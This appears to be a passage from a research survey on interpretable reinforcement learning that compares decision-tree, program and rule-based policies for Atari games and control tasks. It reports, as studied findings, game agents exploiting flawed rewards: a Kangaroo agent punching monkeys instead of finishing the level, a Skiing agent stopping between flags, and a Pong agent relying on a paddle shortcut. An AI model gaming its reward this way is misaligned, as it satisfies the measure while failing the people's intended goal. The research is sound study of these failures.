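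Later work has questioned how good VIPER's trees are. In 2024 experiments, Kohler and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size performed about equally on the standard version of Pong. They suggest that inaccurate Q-values from the teacher, oblique tests, or their way of limiting tree size may explain the difference. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible performance for their size.

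### Learning a tree directly

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a copied tree can also perform arbitrarily worse than the network, and may be large because it reproduces details of the network's behaviour that the task doesn't need. They instead turn building a tree into a task that a reinforcement learning agent can learn.

The agent gets extra actions, each of which tests one input against a value. Its policy sees only a lower and an upper bound on each input, which start at 0 and 1. Suppose the second input is 0.23 and the agent tests whether it is above 0.5. It isn't, so the upper bound drops to 0.5. Each test carries a small penalty, which encourages short trees. When the agent takes a real action, such as moving the paddle, the environment moves on and the bounds return to 0 and 1.

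A policy that depends only on the bounds is a decision tree. The bounds identify a node, and the policy's choice is either the test at that node or the action at a leaf. To write out the tree, a program starts from the initial bounds, looks up the policy's choice at each node, and follows both answers to each test until every branch ends in an action. A neural network can learn this policy, and the tree can then replace the network without changing its decisions.

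The drawback is that the problem becomes partially observable. The agent has to choose its next test without access to the state, because a node in a tree applies the same test to every state that reaches it. For the same reason, the policy can't use memory of earlier steps or choose at random. Topin and colleagues made training easier by giving the full state to the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates values. The critic isn't part of the finished tree.

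Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) showed in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* that this was not enough even for very simple problems. In each of their seven tasks, the agent had to sort 16 points into two classes, and a tree with three tests could classify every point correctly. Neither of the two algorithms they tried found the best tree consistently. When they replaced the neural networks with exact tables, the same method found it every time, so the networks' approximation errors caused the failures.

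A common result was a tree with no tests. A test helps only if the right tests and actions follow it, which an untrained agent hasn't yet learned. Guessing therefore looks better at first, and the agent stops trying tests before it can discover their value.

For classification, Kohler and colleagues made the problem fully observable by averaging over the mix of examples that reaches each node. They could do this because the mix depends only on the data and the tests above the node. Their algorithm provably approaches the best trade-off between size and accuracy. In a game, however, each action affects which states come next, so the mix at one node depends on the actions chosen throughout the tree. They left this case as an open problem.

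### Trees and programs that gradients can train

Another way to learn a tree directly is to soften its tests. In a differentiable tree, a test sends the state down both branches, and the share that goes down the "true" branch is

$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(w \cdot x - b)}},$$

where $x$ contains the inputs, $w$ their weights, $b$ the threshold, and $\alpha$ the steepness of the transition. The action is a blend of all the leaves, so a small change in any weight changes the output slightly, and ordinary gradient training works.

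The soft tree isn't readable, because every leaf contributes to every decision. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) describes the usual conversion, which keeps only the input with the largest weight at each node and makes the threshold hard. This can change decisions. Suppose a node has weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for distance, with a threshold of 0. For a speed of −0.5 and a distance of 1, the weighted sum is 0.2, so the "true" branch counts for more than the "false" one. After the conversion, only speed counts, and the tree follows the "false" branch.

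Extracting a single program from a trained blend can sharply reduce performance. π-PRL trains a weighted blend of many programs and then keeps only the most probable one. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze, the blend scored 363, but the extracted program scored −506, and further training raised this only to −224. Hu and colleagues' later method, DiPRL, penalises the entropy $H$ of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread over the programs, so that the weight gradually concentrates on one program during training. The share of the blend that extraction discards is at most $1 - e^{-H}$, or 22% for an entropy of 0.25 and 0.4% for an entropy of 0.004. DiPRL's program scored 220 in the maze, far above the −657 of a standard neural agent but below the unreadable blend.

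Hirota and colleagues instead optimise the hard version of the tree throughout training, and they get their best results by starting from a distilled tree. On a moon-landing task with strong wind and random disturbances, a distilled tree scored 125. Further reinforcement learning raised this to 259, close to the 272 of a small neural network, using 171 parameters to the network's 450. Each leaf contains a linear formula over all the inputs rather than a single action, so these trees are less simple than they sound.

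They also built trees that output ten actions at once, because a single action from any of these policies doesn't reveal what the agent will do next. The agent carries out only the first action and displays the rest as a forecast. In one test on the windy lander, they simulated a tree's planned actions to predict whether the lander would crash. The prediction was correct in 65 of 96 runs, with 29 false alarms and two missed crashes. Adding forecasts makes the trees harder to read, since the number of parameters rose from 50 to 374 on the ordinary lander.

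### A program that drives a racing car

The best-known readable driving policy from this line of research controls a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) gave the agent readings from 29 sensors, such as engine speed and position on the track, and had it choose the steering and acceleration. The agent received no camera images and drove without other traffic.

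The space of possible programs is vast, so a person first writes a sketch, which fixes a program's general form and leaves gaps. In TORCS, the sketch allows if-else conditions that switch between PID controllers. These are standard engineering formulas that correct a measured quantity according to its current error, accumulated error and rate of change. The algorithm trains a neural driver and then searches for a program that imitates it. In each round, it tries programs similar to the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the one that best matches the neural driver. Like VIPER, it also lets the program drive and records what the neural driver would have done in the same situations.

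The program for acceleration uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 (on the sensor's scale) if the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration is

$$3.97\,e_t + 0.01\sum_{i=t-4}^{t} e_i + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the engine speed and $e_t$ is the target minus $r_t$. In other words, the car accelerates harder when the engine is too slow and eases off when its speed is already rising. The formula also lets a reader notice something odd. The position sensor runs from −1 to 1 across the track, so the car is hardly ever within 0.001 of the centre, and the condition should make little difference. On the easier of the two training tracks, programs without any conditions were in fact only 0.04 seconds per lap slower.

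| Test | Neural driver | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.27 s | 61.56 s |
| Lap time, harder track | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |
| Races completed on four unfamiliar tracks | 0 | 4 |
| Distance before a crash on the harder track, with two sensors failing half the time | 71 m | 1,477 m |

The program was 13% slower than the neural driver on one track and 45% slower on the other, but it drove much better on new tracks and with faulty sensors. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the sketch, which rules out the neural driver's abrupt steering. Without the sketch, twelve hours of search found no program that could complete a lap. The same happened when the neural driver didn't label the states the program itself reached. People therefore supplied much of the solution when they wrote a sketch that had the car use PID controllers.

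More recent work also relies on human knowledge to narrow the search. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) learns programs for factory scheduling without a neural teacher. Each program takes as input five concepts that describe the state, such as the share of machines that are free, and chooses among five rules of thumb that factories already use, such as taking the shortest operation first. The search alternates between changing the program's structure and tuning its numbers. The resulting programs beat both the individual rules and neural schedulers, even with only 100 training episodes. But each condition is a weighted sum of all five concepts, so it is easier to calculate than to put into words.

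### How the search grows

Kohler and colleagues' 2023 analysis shows how quickly the search for a tree grows. If a state has $d$ inputs, each test can use one of $p$ thresholds, and the agent can make up to $M$ tests before acting, the number of different sets of bounds is at most

$$(2pd)^M.$$

The factor of 2 is there because each test has two possible answers. With one threshold per input and up to five tests, the limit is 1,024 sets of bounds for MountainCar's two inputs, 102 million for a version of Pong with 20 inputs, and about six trillion for a version of Seaquest with 180 inputs. Each additional test in Seaquest multiplies the limit by another 360. The agent has to learn a choice for each set of bounds it can reach.

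The number of possible logical rules grows in a similar way. Suppose each condition relates two different kinds of object in a given order, such as "player left of ladder". Three kinds of object and two relations give $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ possible conditions, while six kinds and four relations give $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$.

| | 3 kinds of object, 2 relations | 6 kinds of object, 4 relations |
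|---|---|---|
| Possible conditions | 12 | 120 |
| Rules with two conditions | 396 | 42,840 |
| Rules with three conditions | 1,320 | 1,685,040 |
| Sets of five two-condition rules | 79 billion | about $10^{21}$ |

Doubling both the kinds of object and the relations multiplies the number of possible conditions by ten, two-condition rules by more than 100, and five-rule policies by about 15 billion. Adding a second ladder doesn't change these numbers, because a rule with a variable already covers it.

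Oblique trees have the same problem with their inputs. In Seaquest, Kohler and colleagues' 2024 method started from 172 numbers, which form 14,706 pairs. Without simplification, the program ran out of memory. Removing inputs that never change left 54 numbers and 1,431 pairs.

Glanois and colleagues use this growth to explain why readable policies are hard to find for large tasks. In the 2021 preprint of their survey, they compare finding such policies to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs that meet a specification, and call that problem NP-hard. In the 2024 journal version, they instead describe a search space that grows exponentially with the size of the solution. NP-hardness means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case. It concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that any particular game is hard. A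 huge search space doesn't by itself make a problem hard either. There are more than three million ways to order ten cards, but anyone can sort them in a few seconds. Only experiments can show whether a search will find a good readable policy for a given task.

### Forty thousand small policies

The largest such experiment is the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues that produced the three-line MountainCar policy. They distilled existing neural agents into about 40,000 simpler policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees, and small neural networks.

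They used two proxies for human effort. The time a policy takes to choose an action represents the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the size of its code in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. Before measuring, they rewrote each policy in plain Python with every operation spelled out, because standard software libraries run so efficiently that policies of very different sizes took almost the same time. The two measures sometimes ranked policies differently, since trees ran faster than neural networks, but a network could have shorter code than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

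Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 state dimensions, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. A policy solved an Atari game if it matched a human's score or the neural expert's, whichever was lower. That threshold was 14 points in Pong and 2,000 in Seaquest.

Kohler and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the best policies' decision time and code size from properties of the task. The number of state dimensions was the strongest predictor of decision time, with an importance of 81 out of 100, compared with 11 for the next property, the length of the expert's episodes. It was also the strongest predictor of code size, but with an importance of only 36. They conclude that their results support Glanois and colleagues' claim about high-dimensional tasks.

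That conclusion needs some qualification because part of the link between dimensions and decision time is simple arithmetic. A linear policy multiplies every input by a weight for every action, which takes 120 multiplications in Pong and 3,240 in Seaquest, regardless of how good the policy is. The prediction also rests on only 16 environments, four of them Atari games, and Seaquest differs from Pong in more than its number of inputs, such as having 18 actions instead of six.

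The failure in Seaquest may also be due more to the models' small size than to their readability. The nominal tree sizes stopped at 128 nodes, and the networks, which also failed, had at most two layers of 16 units. A larger tree might have succeeded, although it would have been harder to read. The Atari results come from only five repetitions of each of two distillation methods. All the policies learned by imitation, so the results don't show what direct learning could achieve. The policies also got their objects from OCAtari, so the experiment doesn't test policies that start from pixels.

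### Does readability cost performance?

Kohler and colleagues' results don't support the assumption, common among researchers, that a more readable policy always performs worse. On the moon lander, policies could become considerably more readable before their reward fell, although the best compromise between readability and reward was a small neural network. In Pong the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of readability solved the game. This may be because a simple model can't copy the accidental details of its teacher's behaviour, and so performs better in new situations.

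Other studies report mixed results. Higher scores are better throughout the table, but scores in different rows aren't directly comparable because the studies used different versions of the tasks.

| Study | Task | Readable policy | Its score | Neural network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringer and Tokic (2026), *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* | Moon lander | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |
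| Hu and colleagues | Moon lander | Program | 260 | 283 |
| Hirota and colleagues | Moon lander | Tree, 50 parameters | 298 | 294 |
| Bastani and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Tree, 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d (walking robot) | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The tree in the first row beat its teacher, but the teacher was weak. The other studies' networks scored 283 and 294 on similar lander tasks, well above the tree's 233. The first row therefore doesn't show that a policy can be made readable without losing performance. Hirota and colleagues' result is better evidence, because their tree performed about as well as a strong network. For the two robots, the smaller trees lost almost half the network's score or more. Bastani and colleagues' HalfCheetah tree kept nearly all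 of it, but with almost 10,000 nodes it is too large to read as a whole.

Pruning can sometimes make a large tree readable again. Ringer and Tokic remove the nodes that a tree visits least often, run the policy again, and keep the change only if the reward stays high enough. For a moon lander with continuous controls, this reduced a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while the average score fell from 237 to 206, still above the 200 that counts as solving the task. Scores varied so much between episodes that small differences mean little. The method also poses a safety risk, because a node that the policy rarely visits may handle a rare emergency. If that emergency doesn't occur in the test runs, the reward check won't prevent the node from being deleted.

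The strongest evidence against a necessary trade-off comes from two results that Kohler and colleagues cite. Mania and colleagues showed in 2018 that linear policies can solve simulated robot tasks, and Mansour and colleagues proved in 2022 that a small oblique tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. Good policies of a simple form therefore exist for some tasks, but a learning algorithm may not find them in others. Kohler and colleagues also object that Mansour and colleagues assumed their trees were interpretable because they are trees, without checking. The same doubt applies to linear policies. A linear policy for HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs and six motors, needs 102 weights. Anyone could use those weights to calculate what a motor will do next, but explaining from them why the robot runs instead of falling over would be much harder.

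## Whole agents from pixels to action: what was built and what stayed opaque

A readable policy needs meaningful inputs, so the agents in this section combine a readable policy with an object extractor whose output it can act on. They all come from one research group at the Technical University of Darmstadt and mostly play Atari games.

### Objects, then relations, then a tree

SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, split the policy into three steps. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write them as

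$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t.$$

The first step turns the recent frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$, with properties such as class, position, and position one step earlier. The second step computes relations $\Gamma_t$, for example the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle. People write these functions in advance, so this step involves no learning. The third step chooses the action $a_t$. For this, Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network for 20 million frames with PPO and then used VIPER to distil it into a decision tree.

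The relations mainly help the tree-based agents, which did worse without them in six of nine games. The networks did worse without them only in Seaquest. A network can compute a distance from two positions, which an ordinary tree can't do.

Before training, designers can also guide the agent by deleting objects, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, or by adding a reward based on the relations. The table shows average scores for five of the games.

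| Game | SCoBots, guided | SCoBots, unguided | Pixel agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −4,336 |

These results need some caution because the pixel agents had to find the objects in the image, while SCoBots got them from the game's memory through OCAtari. The pixel agents were also weak for their type, since the same kind of agent scored 13,297 on an older version of Kangaroo.

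### The Pong shortcut

The unguided Pong agent scored 17.2 out of 21, with no sign of a problem in the score. But when Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's path for one game situation, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed to largely ignore the ball.

This strategy works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. To measure how closely, the researchers had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and the ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship, was 0.996. The rank correlations were 0.995 (Spearman) and 0.964 (Kendall). In ordinary games, an agent that follows the paddle therefore earns nearly the same reward as one that follows the ball, so training does little to favor following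 the ball.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both the unguided SCoBots and the pixel agents dropped to about the level of random play. The pixel agents had apparently learned the same shortcut, even though saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles as important.

Hiding a paddle also creates a screen that no agent saw in training, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the drop. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but stopping it after it returns the ball, which breaks the correlation. Delfosse and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the saliency maps were misleading.

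To repair the agent, they removed the opponent from its list of objects. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, and it scored no lower in the ordinary game than before. They also report that agents stopped relying on the opponent when given an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. An engineer could repair a pixel agent similarly by painting over the opponent's paddle, but would first have to know that the agent relied on it.

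Such a shortcut can be less obvious in a tree than one might expect. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) includes a whole SCoBots tree for Pong, though it may not be the one that revealed the shortcut. The tree has 31 tests, and a single decision can take up to ten. Twenty-six tests mention the ball and only five mention the opponent, so a reader who counted names would probably conclude that the agent follows the ball. Five tests use the difference between a horizontal and a vertical position, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's horizontal position, which has no everyday meaning. Four others lead to the same action whatever their result.

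Named relations also make it easy to write new rewards, but these can also lead to unwanted behavior. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more than rescuing the young kangaroo, and the unguided agents scored well without finishing the level. With an extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo, the guided agents finished the level every time. In Skiing, the designers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. They had to add a second reward for speed.

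### Did SCoBots solve Seaquest?

Kohler and colleagues found no small distilled policy that reached 2,000 points in Seaquest, while the guided SCoBots agent averaged 2,411. The SCoBots result could be an important counterexample to Kohler and colleagues' conclusion about high-dimensional tasks, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

Kohler and colleagues' policies received 180 numbers and chose among 18 actions. For the guided SCoBots agent, designers kept only each object's class, orientation, and current and previous position, removed all relations, and limited the agent to six actions. The unguided agent scored 1,055, well below the threshold, so the guided agent's success depended on people deciding what it could ignore.

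The trees' sizes are also hard to compare. Kohler and colleagues' trees had nominal sizes of 4 to 128 nodes, but Delfosse and colleagues report no size for their Seaquest tree, so a reader can't tell whether it is small enough to understand. They attribute the 2,411 points to this distilled tree, and the result does show that a tree can pass 2,000 points with a shorter, hand-picked list of inputs and actions. The 2,411 points are still only 12% of the way from random play to the human score.

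### Replacing the true objects with extracted ones

SCoBots' objects were nearly perfect because they came from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaced them with objects that a trained component finds in the image.

The extractor is based on SPACE, the network that learns to find objects by redrawing the image. Additional training losses use motion to improve the object positions and penalize the network for describing the same object differently from one frame to the next. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into classes, and a simple tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame. The classes get their names from a small set of images labelled through OCAtari, so the method isn't completely unsupervised.

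After the relation step, the researchers trained a network with PPO and used a method called ECLAIRE to convert it into if-then rules. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest confidence.

They tested the network and the rules with both true and extracted objects, which lets readers separate the effects of perception and distillation. The table compares agents of the same design within each game. The maximum score is 100 in Boxing and 21 in Pong.

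| Agent | Boxing | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 93.0 | 19.0 |
| Network, extracted objects | 65.0 | 16.8 |
| Rules, true objects | 91.2 | 15.0 |
| Rules, extracted objects | 51.8 | 14.4 |
| Pixel agent | 90.3 | 16.4 |

In Boxing, most of the loss comes from perception. Switching the network to extracted objects lowers the score by 28.0 points, and then distilling it into rules lowers it by another 13.2. If distillation comes first, it lowers the score by only 1.8 points, and the switch lowers it by 39.4. The rules copy the network well when the objects are accurate, but much less well when they aren't. This may be because a rule with a fixed threshold can change its output when a position is off by a pixel, while a network's output usually changes more gradually.

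The total loss in Pong is 4.6 points, of which perception accounts for 2.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second. These differences are too small to interpret, because each score averages only five episodes, with standard deviations of two to three points. Grandien and colleagues also trained each agent with a single random seed, so even the large gap in Boxing might change with another training run.

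The Pong result of 14.4 is also the best of four designs, which varied the number of relations and the size of the network. With extracted objects, the rules from the other three scored −3.2, −3.8 and −7.6. The network behind the −7.6 rules scored 16.8, so distillation alone lowered the score by 24.4 points. The table's small loss in Pong therefore isn't typical of the method.

The final rules aren't easy to read either. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that there are many rules with long conditions, and that rules recommending different actions can apply at the same time. To know whether a rule will determine the action, a reader has to check every other rule that might apply with higher confidence.

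### How errors accumulate between components

Separate components are easier to inspect and replace, but errors in each one carry over to those after it. Grandien and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a drawback of the modular design.

The relation step can enlarge errors. Suppose an extractor makes independent errors in each position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. An object's speed is the difference between two positions, so its error has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$ pixels per step. The speed of one object relative to another depends on four positions, so its error grows to 6 pixels per step. If the extractor also misses each object 5% of the time, all four positions are available in only $0.95^4 \approx 81\%$ of cases.

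Missing objects cause another problem. Grandien and colleagues' relation step fills in zero for any relation involving an object the extractor didn't find. A vertical distance of zero between the ball and the paddle normally means they are level, so a reader who looks only at the relations can't tell whether the paddle is level with the ball or the ball is missing.

A good detection score doesn't guarantee a good agent. The extractor's F-score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, was highest in Boxing, yet the agent lost far more there from using extracted objects. Some of that loss may come from the tracker, which the F-score didn't cover. The tracker can confuse objects when they overlap, and boxers spend much of the game close together, but Grandien and colleagues did not test this explanation. In Skiing, the extractor labelled many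 trees as the player, and they did not train an agent for that game.

An agent can learn to cope with some errors if it is trained with them. When Delfosse and colleagues added position errors of 3 pixels and a 5% chance of missing an object, networks trained with this noise did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The Boxing results suggest that a readable policy may be more sensitive to such errors than these networks were. Learning to cope with an extractor's regular mistakes also makes concept leakage possible.

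### Building a policy from skills

Glanois and colleagues suggested in their survey that engineers might handle complex tasks by combining interpretable parts. In 2026, Emunds and colleagues introduced NEXUS, an agent that puts part of this idea to the test. Short rules select a skill at every step, and a neural network for that skill selects the joystick action.

For Seaquest, the agent checks these conditions in order:

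| Condition | Skill |
|---|---|
| Oxygen is low, or the submarine has collected all the divers it can carry | Surface |
| An enemy is close | Fight enemies |
| A diver is available | Rescue divers |
| None of the above | Fight enemies |

Each skill has its own reward function, and all the skills learn from the same recorded play, including steps when another skill was in control. For the Atari games, GPT-4o used each game's manual to propose the skills, their rewards and the rules. The researchers then corrected the code, set thresholds and changed the order of some rules.

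Emunds and colleagues compare NEXUS with NUDGE, an earlier agent from the same group that chooses joystick actions directly with weighted logical rules.

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

The average is the number of checks a reader makes when going through the rules from top to bottom, if every outcome is equally likely. For NEXUS, the four possible outcomes take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, so the average is 3.

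NEXUS's policy is shorter because neural networks make most of its decisions. Two of NUDGE's 16 rules deal with surfacing, four with reaching divers, and ten with aiming, shooting and dodging. NEXUS replaces those ten with one label, "fight enemies". A reader can see that the agent is fighting but not whether it is about to turn left, fire or dive.

NUDGE's longer list isn't completely clear either. Its rules for dodging up and dodging down have identical conditions, so the choice between them depends on the learned weights.

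Emunds and colleagues describe three levels of decreasing transparency in NEXUS:

1. People can trace the choice of skill to one rule.
2. They can read the reward function for each skill, which shows what training encouraged.
3. They can't read how the skill's network chooses an action.

A version with more flexible rules is less transparent at the first level because the rules can allow several skills at once, and a network chooses among them. The rules show which skills the agent may use, but not why it prefers one. The network's choices strongly affect the agent's play. In Seaquest, the agent used the surfacing skill on only 70% of the steps where the rules allowed it, and scores dropped notably when the researchers replaced the network's choices with random ones.

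The next table shows average scores. In the version of Seaquest without enemies, an agent can earn points only by rescuing divers.

| Agent | Seaquest | Seaquest without enemies | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, given objects | 915 | 0 | 550 |
| NUDGE | 47 | 113 | 1,522 |
| NEXUS, network chooses the skill | 2,101 | 0 | 1,889 |
| NEXUS, rules and network choose | 2,186 | 2,483 | 909 |
| NEXUS, rules choose | 2,229 | 9,417 | 1,030 |

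The results without enemies are the best evidence that the readable layer improves the agent's behaviour. All three versions of NEXUS have neural skills with the same kinds of reward, but the one without rules scored zero. When the rules alone choose the skill and no enemy is close, the agent goes to rescue any available diver unless it needs to surface. When a network also chooses, the rules always allow fighting, which may explain that version's lower score. A single network trained on combinations of the skill rewards did much worse than NEXUS in the ordinary games, so dividing the agent into skills seems to help too.

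The comparison of four rules with 16 is less impressive because NUDGE scored only 47 points in Seaquest, below the 68 that Delfosse and colleagues report for random play. In Kangaroo, which has fewer threats, NUDGE outscored both versions of NEXUS that use rules.

In these experiments, NEXUS receives objects directly from a reimplementation of the Atari games instead of extracting them from pixels. Emunds and colleagues assume that an accurate extractor exists, but they also tested the agent with position errors of 3 pixels and a 10% chance of missing an object, in which case the agent kept the object's previous position. In Seaquest, the performance of every version fell sharply when the noise was added only after training, but only slightly when the agent had also trained with it.

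### When a network shares the decision

NEXUS gives the rules and the networks different jobs. BlendRL gives them the same job and mixes their answers. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, calculate the probability of each action as

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z).$$

The network receives the pixels $x$, the logical rules receive the objects $z$, and $\beta$ is the network's share of the decision. In the main version, readable rules also set $\beta$. In Kangaroo, these rules increase the network's share when a monkey or a falling coconut is close, and increase the logical rules' share when nothing is near the player.

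The network can decide the action even when its share is small, because the two sides may not be equally confident. In Shindo and colleagues' worked example, the rules give each action a truth value, and a softmax turns the values $v_a$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{logic}}(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{v_b}}.$$

Suppose there are four actions, and the rules make "up" completely true (1) and the others completely false (0). The formula gives "up" a probability of only 47.5%, whereas a network can put nearly all its probability on one action. The table shows the result when the network has a 30% share.

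| Action | Rules | Network | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 47.5% | 5% | 35% |
| Punch | 17.5% | 95% | 41% |
| Left | 17.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Right | 17.5% | 0% | 12% |

The most likely action is "punch", although the rules have 70% of the weight and favour "up". Someone who read the rules and saw that they had most of the weight would predict the wrong action.

The network also controls the agent at some of the most important moments. Shindo and colleagues left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the instructions for the language model that wrote the rules, to test whether the network could supply the missing skills. During training on Seaquest, the agent first relied mainly on the rules to collect divers, then shifted towards the network as it reached stages with more enemies. An explanation based on the rules would therefore account for less of the agent's behaviour in dangerous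 moments than in quiet ones.

The combination played well in Emunds and colleagues' tests, where BlendRL averaged 2,139 points in Seaquest, close to NEXUS, and 24,756 in the version without enemies, far more than NEXUS. These scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 1,636 and 29,438. The original BlendRL paper reports 95% of human performance in Seaquest, but 2,139 points is about a tenth of the human score in Delfosse and colleagues' table, so scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

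### What each agent leaves opaque

Most of these agents took their objects from the game or its memory. So did INTERPRETER, an oblique-tree method that Kohler and colleagues tested on Atari games in 2024. BlendRL also uses pixels, but only in its opaque network. Of these agents, only Grandien and colleagues' has a readable part that works with objects extracted from images.

None of the agents learns a transition model, so all of them fail the strict definition of full interpretability. The closest thing to such a model is a hand-written SCoBots relation that extends an object's path in a straight line. The agents also fall short of the lenient definition, because none has been shown to have readable processing from image to action.

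| Agent | What people can read | What stays opaque | What the agent lacks or gets from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots | Relations, added rewards, and the tree if it is small | Any extractor that replaces OCAtari, if it is a neural network | Objects from OCAtari; no transition model |
| Grandien and colleagues' agent | Relations and individual rules | The object extractor, and in practice the rule set as a whole | Class names from labelled images; no transition model |
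| NUDGE | Individual rules and their weights | Any neural extractor that supplies its objects | Objects and definitions of the conditions; no transition model |
| BlendRL | Logical rules, and the rules that set the network's share | The network that reads pixels and helps choose every action | Objects from OCAtari for the rules; no transition model |
| NEXUS, rules choose | The choice of skill and each skill's reward | The choice of action within each skill | Objects from the game; no transition model |
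| NEXUS, rules and network choose | The list of allowed skills and each skill's reward | The choice among allowed skills, and the choice of action | Objects from the game; no transition model |

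## Reading a trained network after the fact

Researchers can keep a neural network and try to work out what it computes, instead of replacing it with readable parts. This doesn't change how well the agent performs, and it also works on networks that have already been trained. But the researchers have to show that their explanation is true of the network and not merely plausible.

### Saliency maps

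One common way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the frame, run the network on the altered frame, and record how much the action scores change. Repeating this for every patch produces a heat map of the areas that most affect the output. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour.

Saliency maps are easy to overinterpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on these maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could refute this.

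A blurred patch also never occurs in the real game, so the network's response to it may mean little. Atrey and colleagues therefore changed the game itself, using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects. If an agent has learned a concept such as "tunnel", the saliency map should highlight the tunnel wherever it is.

| Explanation suggested by the maps | Change to the game | Result |
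|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims the ball at a tunnel through the bricks | Moved the bricks and tunnel sideways | The highlight weakened on the left and strengthened on the right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomised, froze or counted down the score | Rewards fell by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed |
| The Amidar agent looks out for nearby enemies | Moved enemies closer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on the highlight |

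The second result partly supports the maps, which correctly marked the on-screen score as important, since changing it did harm the agent. But the maps looked much the same whether a change did little harm or a lot, so they reveal little about how the agent used the score. The experiments cover one type of agent in two games, and they don't prove that the Breakout agent never aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing them by experiment. The failure of saliency maps to reveal the Pong shortcut supports this advice.

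### Surrogate models and SILVER

Researchers call a distilled model a surrogate if the network still chooses the actions. Saulières lists 34 works that explain policies with surrogates, half of them decision trees. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values to choose the states the surrogate learns from.

Shapley values come from game theory and divide a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the $n$ input features. If $v(C)$ is the network's expected output when only the features in the set $C$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

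$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. This is the average change from learning feature $i$, over every order in which the features could become known.

Suppose a network's probability of braking is 0.2 on average, 0.6 given only the distance to an obstacle, 0.3 given only the speed, and 0.9 given both. Distance adds 0.4 when it comes before speed and 0.6 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The Shapley value of speed is 0.2, and the two values add up to the total increase of 0.7.

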